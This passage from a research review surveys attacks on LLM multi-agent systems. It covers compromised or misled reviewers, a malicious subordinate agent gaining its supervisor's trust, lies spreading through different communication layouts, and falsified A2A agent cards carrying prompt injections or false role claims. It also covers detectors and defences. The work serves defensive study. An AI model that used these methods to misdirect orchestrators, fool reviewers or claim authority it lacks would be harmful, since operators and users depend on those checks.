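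With only a coder and a tester, the malicious function survived in 100% of cases when the attacker could reinsert it after every revision. Adding a reviewer that had to approve the code cut this to 6.71% on GPT-4.1 mini. The reviewer was told to check whether the code was correct, not whether it was secure. On two much smaller models, Code Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, the attack still succeeded about 95% of the time.

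The results from Bowers and colleagues give a rough idea of what an attacker could gain by making the reviewer careless, although the study did not alter the reviewer. A reviewer that approves everything offers no more protection than having none, so the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 mini would rise from 6.71% to about 100%. The attacker would gain little on the smaller models, where the reviewer already provides little protection.

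An attacker without access to a reviewer's instructions may also be able to mislead it. Bowers and colleagues tested an agent whose only job was to look for security problems in the finished code. When the attacker added misleading text to the malicious code, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 71.95%.

An altered reviewer of this kind still needs someone else to write the harmful code. The trading team's risk manager was more dangerous because it both checked for risk and made the final decision, so one attack removed the safeguard and produced the result the attacker wanted. Na and colleagues consider it a design risk to combine these roles without a later check. The library would be safer if its reviewer could block pages but not publish them.

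### A subordinate that wins over its supervisor

An agent with a narrow role can also gain influence its operator never gave it. In *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a malicious subordinate tried to get its supervisor to involve it in work outside its assigned scope. In the library, for example, a researcher that should only look up dates might get the orchestrator to send readers' private messages to it.

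The simulated system had one supervisor and nine subordinates, each with a fixed set of tools for work such as payments or messaging. The attacker controlled one or more subordinates. It could send messages through the normal channels and publish material on the web, but it couldn't change the supervisor's instructions or any other agent's role, tools or memory. The attacker made one attack during a legitimate task. The supervisor then received two to four ordinary tasks, and the researchers checked whether the malicious agent took part in tasks outside its scope.

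The table shows results for six supervisor models when the malicious agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash. "Involved" means the malicious agent took part in any way, including by advising the supervisor. "Took over" means the supervisor gave the task to the malicious agent, which then passed the work to the right agent and reported back.

| Supervisor | Attacker's own messages only: involved | Took over | Also using other agents: involved | Took over |
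|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 61% | 62% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58% | 57% | 59% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 56% | 54% | 51% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 36% | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 31% | 33% | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most vulnerable supervisor in both kinds of attack. When the malicious agent also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used only its own messages, it became involved in 85% of the tasks. Most of the users' work still got done. Message-only attacks reduced task completion by 2 to 11 percentage points, so a user who looked only at the results might not notice anything wrong.

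The malicious agent's influence could also outlast the attack. In one sequence of 100 tasks on Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent made its ninth and last attempt at task 63. Its involvement continued to rise, peaking at about 67% near task 80, because the supervisor's memory still contained the earlier messages. This was a single illustrative run, so it does not show how often the effect persists.

These results are the clearest evidence that trust matters separately from tools, because the malicious agent's tools never changed. However, the experiment measured the agent's access to work and information it should not have had, and did not measure harm such as stolen data or payments.

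This may explain the apparent disagreement with *TAMAS*, where an agent that could act only by persuading others failed in every test. The *TAMAS* agent had to get its colleagues to do something harmful, while the malicious subordinate only had to be consulted. The supervisors in the newer study also ran on different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### What would a fair comparison require?

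None of these experiments changed a role's tools while keeping its authority, its position and the attack the same. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible, and reporting any others that change with it. In the library, a researcher could give the planner and the coder the same tools, then make the same alteration to each in turn. Repeating the test with the write tools removed from one agent would show how much those tools add to the effect of the alteration.

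Testing one agent at a time can still miss the importance of roles that back each other up. Suppose the library's reviewer and orchestrator can each stop a false page. Altering either one alone would do no damage, so both would seem unimportant. Altering both would let the page through.

*MAStrike* (2026) criticises earlier work for choosing which agents to attack based on their job descriptions or the system's layout, without measuring how much each agent contributes to safety. It proposes measuring this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference an agent makes when added to every possible group of the others. If only the reviewer and orchestrator can stop the false page, each receives half the credit for preventing it. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so an exact calculation needs 32 groups for five agents and more than a thousand for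 ten.

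## How does the communication layout change the damage?

No layout was the safest in every experiment. Chains usually limited the damage best when researchers counted the affected agents, but often did worst when they looked at the group's finished work. Results for hierarchies also conflict, largely because the attack started at the top in some studies and lower down in others.

### How many agents can a message reach?

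Suppose an attacker's text enters the library team through one agent, and every agent passes on what it reads. If only the starting agent is active in round one, the number of agents that the text can reach by round $r$ is

$$n(r) = \left|\{\, i : d(s,i) \le r-1 \,\}\right|,$$

where $s$ is the starting agent and $d(s,i)$ is the smallest number of links from $s$ to agent $i$.

| Layout and starting agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
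|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, from the planner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Star, from the planner | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Star, from the orchestrator | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hierarchy, from the orchestrator | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Complete graph, from any agent | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Where the text starts can matter as much as the layout. In the star, text from the planner must pass through the orchestrator, which delays it by a round. In the chain, text from the reviewer reaches only the orchestrator, because the links run one way. These numbers are upper limits, since an agent may ignore or correct what it receives.

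The round-one limit of one agent in five probably explains the 20% ceiling on first-round success in Zhu and colleagues' attack by an ordinary user, though this is an inference from the experiment's design. If the attack enters at one end of a chain, the same reasoning gives a limit of 60% in round three. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 93.8% in that round across all layouts, so under that limit at most about 15% of its systems were chains. If the comparison of layouts used the same 250 systems, its result for chains is based on fewer than 40 of them.

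### Hierarchies did worst and chains best under a user's attack

Zhu and colleagues found that, averaged over models, attacks succeeded most often in hierarchies, followed by complete graphs, and least often in chains. They attribute the chain's resistance to its having fewer links. But layout made a large difference for Llama 3 70B and little for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, while attacks on Qwen2.5 32B succeeded often in every layout.

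Messages take longer to reach every agent in a chain, and this delay could account for part of the chain's advantage. Even if every agent turned harmful as soon as a message reached it, the average rate over all eight rounds would be 75% for a chain and 90% for a hierarchy or complete graph. By the last round, the highest possible rate is the same for all three layouts, because all five agents have been active since round five at the latest. If the chain still had an advantage in round eight, it would have to come from something else, such as agents in a chain reading fewer harmful messages.

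Delay in the attack's spread cannot explain why hierarchies did worse than complete graphs, because in both layouts the attack started at an agent linked to all the others and could reach everyone by round two. The language model that chose the layouts may have chosen hierarchies more often for kinds of work that were easier to attack, which would make hierarchies look more dangerous than they are. Running the same team in every layout would remove this problem.

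### One lying agent in five layouts

Yu and colleagues kept the team and the questions the same and arranged the six GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, a ring, a binary tree (in which each agent has at most two others below it), a star or a complete graph. The attacker controlled one agent's system prompt and had that agent defend a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents before they read any messages and after the last of ten rounds, averaged over three runs.

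| Layout | True-or-false facts | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.46% to 84.18% | 64.88% to 65.35% | 86.55% to 83.72% |
| Ring | 93.86% to 78.17% | 63.94% to 61.42% | 87.08% to 83.89% |
| Binary tree | 93.86% to 75.03% | 63.15% to 57.48% | 87.61% to 83.01% |
| Star | 95.03% to 66.80% | 64.09% to 53.54% | 86.73% to 84.78% |
| Complete graph | 94.12% to 80.39% | 63.62% to 58.27% | 87.08% to 85.84% |

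One lying agent in the star layout reduced accuracy on factual questions from 95.03% to 66.80%, the largest fall in the experiment. The chain layout lost the least accuracy on factual questions and none on common-sense questions. On mathematics, the layouts' final accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself.

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, but the complete graph fits that conclusion poorly. It has the most links, yet it did better than the ring, the tree and the star on facts, and better than every other layout on mathematics.

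### Where did the liar sit?

The liar's position explains the results better than the number of links does. Yu and colleagues' graph statistics imply that the liar sat at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star. Comparing the chain with the star therefore also compares a badly placed liar with a very well placed one.

The same statistics imply that the star was not a plain star. Yu and colleagues calculate each layout's network efficiency, the average of $1/d_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs of agents, where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between agents $i$ and $j$. In a plain star of six agents, 10 of the 30 ordered pairs are one step apart and 20 are two steps apart, which gives

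$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 20 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{30} = 0.667.$$

The published figure of 0.833 is the value for a star whose five outer agents are also linked in a ring. In that layout, 20 ordered pairs of agents are one step apart and 10 are two steps apart, which gives 0.833.

This layout is almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' hierarchy, which is also a star with links between neighbours, so the two studies agree more than their different names for it suggest. In both, the damage was greatest when the attack started at the centre of this layout, and on most measures it was smallest in a chain.

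Yu and colleagues also tested whether the liar's eigenvector centrality could predict the damage. This standard measure rates an agent highly if its neighbours are themselves well connected. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was −0.90 on both facts and common-sense questions. A negative correlation is what one would expect if a more central liar does more harm, though Yu and colleagues read it as evidence that the measure does not reflect safety. In nine of the ten possible pairs of layouts, the one with the more central liar finished with lower accuracy, and in the tenth the two liars were equally central.

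On mathematics the correlation was only 0.10, whereas network efficiency correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Efficient layouts may have helped because the links that carry lies also carry correct answers.

The star may have done so much worse than the complete graph because its agents read fewer honest messages, even though the liar could reach every agent directly in both. The liar sends one of the three messages that an outer agent reads each round in the star, but only one of the five that an honest agent reads in the complete graph.

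Results with more attackers support this explanation. On mathematics, the complete graph was the most accurate layout with one attacker, but its accuracy fell from 89.38% with no attackers to 44.25% with five. The chain was the most accurate layout for five of the six attacker counts that Yu and colleagues tested. Agents in a complete graph hear from every other agent, including every attacker, which protects them only while most of the others are honest.

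Adding honest agents helped less than one might expect. On factual questions, increasing the number of honest agents from seven to nine lowered the star's accuracy from 74.88% to 71.1%. In a star with an outer ring, each outer agent still receives messages from only the centre and two neighbours when new agents join.

### False facts spread, but bias and harmful content mostly did not

Yu and colleagues ran the same five layouts with an attacker that defended stereotypes. The honest agents judged whether 103 stereotyped statements were true, and their final accuracy was at least 99.8% in every layout. If anything, they influenced the attacker, whose accuracy in the complete graph rose from 4.7% to 22.8%. Because the honest agents were almost always right in every layout, the experiment cannot show which layout resists bias best.

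To test harmful content, Yu and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave malicious traits to five of the six agents in a complete graph. An automated moderation tool gave these five agents' output an average toxicity score of 0.920 and the sixth agent's output a score of 0.097. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model sensitive to openly harmful text, while false statements are harder for it to recognise.

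This test was easier to pass than it may seem. The honest agent's only instruction was to take part in a discussion, so it had no harmful request to fulfil and no tools to misuse. A low toxicity score means that it did not repeat what it read. It might still have helped a malicious agent that asked for something innocent-sounding.

Zhu and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this, because harmful output reached nearly every agent when the group ran on some models. But their agents also read the user's original text, while the honest agent in Yu and colleagues' test saw the attack only through the other agents' messages.

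### The case for hierarchies

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality. The attacker either rewrote one agent's role to make the agent commit subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into that agent's messages.

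| Structure | Systems | Altered agent | Agent that gives the final result | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with one-way messages | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester | 23.7% |
| Flat, with messages in both directions | CAMEL, SPP | Assistant or programmer | User agent or general assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical, with an agent above the others | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5% |

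The hierarchies lost the least and the linear systems the most, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and with both methods of introducing mistakes. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which do not average to 5.5%, so the order of the structures is more reliable than the exact size of the gaps.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same question. In MAD, for example, two debaters answer and a judge compares their answers, so an honest debater can expose a mistake. In the linear systems, one agent writes the code and no other agent offers an alternative. This is an argument for having two agents do the same job. A hierarchy like the library team, in which every worker has a different job, would lack that protection.

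The altered agent was also never the one that gave the final result. In a small extra test on programming, Huang and colleagues varied which agent they altered. In CAMEL, accuracy was 29.3% when they altered the agent that receives instructions and 25.3% when they altered the one that gives them. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8% with an altered coder and 22.0% with an altered product manager. Gaps of four or five points on 164 problems are small, but in both systems altering the agent that assigned the work did more damage.

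The averages may make the hierarchies look more resilient than they are, for two reasons. First, inserted mistakes sometimes improved a group's work, because an obvious error led other agents to check the whole answer again. This happened in MAD, AgentVerse and CAMEL but never in the linear systems, so it offsets some of the damage in the hierarchical average. Second, Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on programming, where mistakes did the most harm, while both hierarchies were also tested on the three easier tasks.

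### Why do the studies disagree?

These studies cannot settle whether hierarchies as such are safe, because "hierarchy" means different things in them. They also differ in the changed agent's position and in how they measure damage.

| Study | Where the attack started | What the researchers measured | Result for chains | Result for hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | At the agent linked to all the others, in a hierarchy | Harmful output from the agents | Least damage | Most damage |
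| Yu and colleagues, facts | End of the chain, root of the tree, centre of the star | Accuracy of honest agents | Least damage | Tree second worst, ringed star worst |
| Huang and colleagues | At a worker, never the final agent | Quality of the final result | Most damage | Least damage |

The results for hierarchies conflict mostly because the attack starts at different positions. An attacker at the top speaks to everyone, while one lower down has to get past the agent above it. The results can therefore both be true, and both are consistent with the finding that altering the final decision-maker does the most damage. The number of altered agents cannot explain the disagreement, because each of these comparisons started with only one agent under attack.

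The choice of measure matters more for chains. Suppose the library's reviewer changes the opening date just before the page goes to the orchestrator. The planner, researcher and coder still have the right date, so only two of the five agents are wrong. But the librarian sees only the page, which is also wrong. Averaging over agents therefore makes the chain look much safer than checking the page does.

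The two measures can even disagree about which agent in a chain is the most dangerous to lose. Suppose each later agent has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake. If $k$ agents come after it, the mistake survives with probability

$$(1 - 0.3)^k.$$

A mistake by the planner has to pass four agents and reaches the finished page 24% of the time, while a mistake by the reviewer has to pass only one and reaches it 70% of the time. The planner's mistake can still mislead more agents. Real agents may catch fewer mistakes than this, because a coder that receives a false date from the planner may have nothing to check it against.

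An experiment on individual links supports this account of chains. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who could falsify the messages on one link between two agents but could not edit any agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if it made the group's final output wrong on a task the group otherwise did correctly. In customer service, about 35% of attacks succeeded in a chain and about 10% in a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other.

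In a chain, each link is the only route to later agents, so falsifying the messages on one link can replace everything those agents know. In a mesh, the same information usually also arrives by other routes. The task mattered too, with only about 7% of attacks succeeding in debates, where every agent works on the same question and can compare an incoming message with its own answer. Across the study, a fifth of the links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks, so a layout's average can hide a few links much more dangerous than the rest.

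### Who decides which agent acts next?

In the *TAMAS* benchmark, Kavathekar and colleagues compared three AutoGen layouts that differ mainly in how agents take turns. In the first column of the table, an orchestrator plans the work and chooses who acts. In the second, agents act in a fixed order, and in the third, each agent chooses the next one. The figures are average success rates over ten models.

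| Attack | Central orchestrator | Fixed turns | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| False claim of authority in the user's request | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Malicious instruction in material the agents read | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| One erratic agent | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Two colluding agents | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Two contradicting agents | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

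A single erratic agent did about the same damage in all three arrangements. Collusion succeeded about three times as often with fixed turns as with an orchestrator, probably because both colluders have to act and a fixed order guarantees each of them a turn, while an orchestrator or a colleague may never call on one of them. The average collusion success rate for fixed turns includes a doubtful result of 34% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it is still 10.7% without that model.

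Contradicting agents also did the most damage with fixed turns. With no attack, groups with fixed turns correctly used 49% of the tools they needed on average, compared with 46% for groups with an orchestrator and 39% for groups that used handoffs. So although a failed task counts as a successful attack here, the greater damage was not due to these groups being worse at their work.

An orchestrator gave the lowest attack success rate in four of the six rows and the highest in one, where the malicious instruction was in the user's request. Its clearest advantage was against instructions hidden in material the agents read, where it roughly halved the success rate. However, none of these attacks altered the orchestrator. Kavathekar and colleagues call it a single point of failure, and altering it did the most damage in *MADBench*.

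The software that runs a layout may matter too. Kavathekar and colleagues report that groups built in CrewAI were safer than those in AutoGen, and suggest that CrewAI's advance assignment of tasks to agents is the reason. Much of the difference comes from one model. With an orchestrator, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 out of 100 for safety in AutoGen and 77 in CrewAI, largely because it refused more often in CrewAI. The other six models that ran in both had almost equal average scores with an orchestrator, at 30.9 and 30.5. With agents acting in sequence, CrewAI kept an advantage of about five points.

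### What does removing links cost?

An operator might remove links between agents to keep lies from spreading. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered general-knowledge questions, first in a full graph and then in graphs with fewer and fewer links, until only a chain remained. All the graphs were acyclic, so even in the full graph each agent read only the output of the agents before it.

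The researchers selected 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer changed. They then did the reverse with 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly, and gave one agent the right answer. For each question, the total effect of a layout with $N$ agents is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{d_i}},$$

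where $c_i$ is 1 if changing agent $i$'s answer changes whether the group is right, and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the number of links that agent $i$ has.

The chain reduced the effect of a wrong answer by up to 19% compared with the full graph. But the effect of a right answer was 10.5% higher in the full graph than in the chain. The formula divides by the square root of the number of links, which lowers the measured effect of agents in dense graphs, so the difference in how often the group's answer changed was probably larger in both cases.

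Groups with a moderate number of links were the most accurate. The researchers recommend giving many links to agents that are usually right and few to those that are often wrong. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it would make agents with good records the most valuable ones for an attacker to alter, because they would have the most links.

In this study, chains resisted errors well even when judged by the group's final answer, unlike in Huang and colleagues' study and the customer-service results in *MESA*. The six agents had different roles but answered the same question, so each could reject a wrong answer from the agent before it. Chains seem most fragile when each agent depends on the previous one for something it cannot check.

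Layout is also associated with the kinds of mistakes groups make without an attacker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 851 recorded runs in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. In layered pipelines, agents more often withheld or ignored information, while groups with a central agent more often failed to verify their work properly. The runs came from different frameworks, which could explain part of the pattern, but two further sets of runs gave broadly similar results. An attacker's lie may be harder to notice in a layout that already produces the same kind of mistake.

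### Can any layout be called the safest?

No layout has been shown to be the safest for all tasks, attackers and models. Hagag and colleagues found that changing only the task changed how the layouts ranked. When a malicious user asked GPT-4o agents to carry out harmful browser tasks, a star completed 31%, a chain 16% and a mesh 7%. For malicious code, the chain was the riskiest, at 42.5%, compared with 17.5% for a star with four specialists. The chain was also the riskiest on desktop tasks.

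A star layout can weaken refusals even when no agent has been altered. In the browser, the orchestrator divided a harmful request into small steps, such as opening a page or filling in a box, and specialists carried out steps that looked harmless by themselves. The star refused 45% of the requests while planning, compared with 75% for a single agent.

Which layout is most vulnerable can also depend on the model. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled the user's request and one remote agent's hidden instructions. It compared a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph, in which messages can branch but never return to an earlier agent. The basic version of the attack had these success rates.

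| Model | Star | Chain | Directed acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Every layout was the worst, or tied for worst, for at least one model. The directed acyclic graph was the most dangerous for Gemma and the safest for Mistral. Arif and colleagues ran 50 trials per configuration and rounded the rates to the nearest ten points, so the smaller differences mean little. The models were also small, and layout may matter much less for models that rarely complete harmful requests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the browser tests in *ORBIT*.

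The evidence is more consistent about which position in a layout an attacker would want. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studied populations of agents that had to settle on a shared word, with a committed minority that never gave up its own. Controlling the hubs, the agents with the most links, was the most efficient way to overturn the group's choice. In most settings, overturning that choice took a larger minority when any agent could talk to any other than when a network limited who could talk to whom. Tests on fully connected groups may therefore overestimate how well a network with hubs would resist.

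Protecting the best-connected agents is therefore easier to justify than choosing one layout for every system. In the library's star layout, this means restricting who can edit the orchestrator's instructions. In its chain layout, no agent has more than two neighbours, so it matters more to have someone compare the finished page with the original notices.

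## Can an agent falsify the role it advertises to others?

An agent can advertise a job it has no authority to do, and the main protocol for finding other organisations' agents does not check whether the claim is true. In sandbox tests, false claims usually got the agent chosen for the job and often changed the result of the task. There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Researchers have found some questionable advertisements and many malicious add-ons, but the surveys and security reports discussed here contain no confirmed case of harm from a falsified role.

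### How agents find each other

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the team in advance, but an orchestrator can recruit agents from outside. Suppose the library wants its holiday hours in Spanish and none of its five agents can translate. The orchestrator could look for another organisation's translation agent using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, counts more than 150 organisations as supporters. Fewer seem to use it, as Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms do.

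Under A2A, an organisation describes its agent in an agent card, normally stored at a fixed address on its website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an orchestrator requests the cards of one or more candidates and adds their text to its own input. The orchestrator then chooses an agent, sends it the task and passes the result back to the user. No person has to review the cards.

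The A2A Project's *agent discovery* documentation describes two other ways for orchestrators to find cards. One is a registry, which is a catalogue of agents run by a company or marketplace. The other is direct configuration, where developers give the orchestrator a card or its address. With direct configuration, a person chooses the agent, so the orchestrator is less likely to receive a stranger's card.

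A card has 14 fields, eight of which are required. Most of the 14 hold technical details, but the name, description, skills and provider can contain ordinary prose. The orchestrator's model reads this prose, so a card can carry a prompt injection as well as a false claim.

Even without an injection, a card's wording can affect which agent gets the work. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose between competing cards for 106 flight bookings. Depending on the trial, the models picked the same card between 84% and 98% of the time on average. This was a small local test on older models, and they do not report changing the order of the cards, so the order might also have affected the choice.

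### What does a signature prove?

An organisation can sign its agent's card cryptographically, which lets an orchestrator check who published the card and whether anyone has changed it since. But signing is optional, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that this could let attackers forge an agent's capabilities or impersonate a trusted agent.

Requiring signatures would stop only some of these attacks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider two attackers. One breaks into a legitimate organisation's website and replaces its card. Checking the signature should reveal the replacement, unless the attacker also has the signing key. The other sets up a new website and publishes a dishonest card. This attacker can produce a valid signature, because the signature confirms only that the attacker wrote the card.

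Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, express the missing check as a formula. Let $x$ be something that one agent receives from another, such as a card or a message, and let $a$ be an action based on it. The action is authorised only if

$$\text{Auth}(x,a) = \text{Valid}(x) \land \text{Allowed}(x,a),$$

where $\land$ means that both conditions must hold. Signatures, passwords and correct formatting help to establish that $x$ is valid. Whether its sender may decide the matter in question depends on the task. A translation agent with a valid signature still has no authority to change the library's opening hours.

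### What do published cards contain?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards and settled the other ten by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis service and included, amid ordinary marketing text, an instruction for models to recommend this service above others. The service may still do exactly what it advertises, because the labels are based on the text of the cards and nobody tested how the agents behaved. For the same reason, the 27 suspicious cards are not known to be attacks. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, so the number of suspicious cards is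 less certain than the number of malicious ones.

The survey probably missed some cards. It checked registered domains, so it may have missed cards on subdomains, and it could not cover private registries. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online directory, lists 421 providers with cards, of which 258 meet the current specification. By either count, the public network is small, and the share of dishonest cards could change considerably as it grows.

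### Can software detect a dishonest card?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort dishonest cards into three broad groups: those meant to influence which agent the orchestrator selects, those that misrepresent what an agent can do, and those meant to evade detection. They also built SECCARD, a checker that examines a card before the orchestrator reads it. It first confirms that the card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules to look for signs of manipulation and asks an LLM judge to assess the meaning of the text. The judge has no tools or memory, which limits the damage if a card fools it.

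Nine models served as the judge in tests on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, with the 28 suspicious and malicious ones counted as suspect. The second consisted of ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards from the first set. The third was 260 dishonest cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Judge | Suspect real cards caught | Benign real cards flagged | Altered cards caught | Unaltered originals flagged | Synthetic cards caught |
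|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
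| Phi-4 14B | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the altered cards, catching 97.0% of them while wrongly flagging 1.7% of the originals. On the synthetic cards, the nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3%, so how well a checker protects a system depends heavily on which model it uses. Several judges caught every suspect real card, but only by also flagging a large share of the benign ones. An orchestrator that relied on Phi-4 would reject almost half of the honest agents it found.

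The false-alarm rates on the 60 originals may be too low. The researchers picked these cards at random from the 282 benign ones, so each judge should have flagged a similar share of both. But Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 25.9% of the full set and only 5.0% of the sample, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The paper does not explain the gap. For GPT-5.5, the 1.7% rate on the sample is a single card, and its 5.0% rate on the full set is probably a better estimate.

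Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when dishonest cards are rare. If a share $p$ of all cards are dishonest, and a checker catches a share $r$ of those while wrongly flagging a share $f$ of the honest ones, then the proportion of flagged cards that really are dishonest is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the real cards, and 25 of those (64%) were suspect. Suppose an operator cares only about cards as bad as the malicious one, and that one card in 310 is that bad. With the better detection and false-positive rates of 97.0% and 1.7%, only about 16% of the flagged cards would be malicious. The operator would need someone to review the flagged cards, or would have to accept losing some honest agents.

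These tests also leave out the orchestrator. A card that deceives the judge might not deceive the orchestrator, and an agent with an accurate card can still misbehave after it gets the task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* follows the attack from the false claim to the finished task.

### One changed profile, one wrong account

In one of its examples, a supplier asks a company to pay it through a new bank account. A coordinator has to find a service that can report whether the company has approved the change. A payment agent then applies a fixed rule that lets it switch to the new account only if someone has confirmed the request by calling the supplier back and the company has authorised it, neither of which has happened.

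Two services could answer the coordinator's question. One keeps the company's official supplier records. The other, Harbor Supplier Services, belongs to the attacker, who can edit Harbor's public profile and answer requests sent to it but cannot change any other agent. Harbor's private records falsely show that the change has passed both checks.

Liu and colleagues ran the task twice. In the harmless run, Harbor's profile described it as helping with general supplier enquiries, so the coordinator asked the official service and the payment agent kept the old account. In the malicious run, the profile described Harbor as the service that handles account changes. The coordinator asked Harbor, received the false record and passed it on. The payment agent applied the same rule as in the harmless run and marked the new account as ready for use.

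Only Harbor's profile differed between the two runs. Harbor held the same false records in both, but they did no harm until the coordinator asked Harbor for an answer. The payment agent followed its rule correctly each time, so stricter instructions to obey it would not have helped. The coordinator needed to check that Harbor was the authority on this supplier's account. The accounts were simulated, and no money moved.

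### How often does a false role change the outcome?

The full benchmark has 975 such pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. They cover 13 kinds of attack on three protocols: A2A, the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central service. In every pair, the attacker is a legitimate participant with ordinary permissions. The agents ran in OpenClaw, with MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra as the model.

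Liu and colleagues separate the success of an attack from the harm it causes. An attack succeeds locally if it achieves its immediate aim, such as getting the wrong agent selected. Let $A$ be the completed pairs in which this happened, and $H$ those among them in which it also led to a harmful result, such as a wrong payment decision. The conversion rate is then

$$\frac{|H|}{|A|}.$$

Local success was often at or above 90%, while conversion ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The table gives the range across the three models for the two classes of attack closest to falsifying a role. Identity attacks put the wrong participant in a job or credit one participant with another's work. Capability attacks exploit a mismatch between what an agent advertises and what it is able or allowed to do.

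| Protocol | Attack | Local success | Conversion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Identity | 98.0–100.0% | 84.9–87.5% |
| A2A | Capability | 97.3–99.9% | 80.7–83.3% |
| ANP | Identity | 78.0–98.0% | 60.0–100.0% |
| ANP | Capability | 100.0% | 92.0–100.0% |
| BCS | Identity | 78.0–98.0% | 80.6–100.0% |
| BCS | Capability | 91.3–100.0% | 86.8–100.0% |

Falsified roles were therefore among the more harmful attacks in the benchmark. In every row of the table, later agents corrected the mistake in fewer than half of the cases where the wrong agent got the job. This makes sense if the later agents have no other source for the information, as in the payment example.

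The lowest conversion rates came from attacks in which a message claimed more authority than its sender had. On ANP, these messages nearly always reached the next agent, but only 7.1% to 19.4% of the local successes led to harm. Agents often asked for evidence or checked the claim against other information, and some wrote their own scripts to verify it. Attacks that redirected messages on BCS succeeded locally less often, 48.3% to 66.7% of the time, but every local success led to harm.

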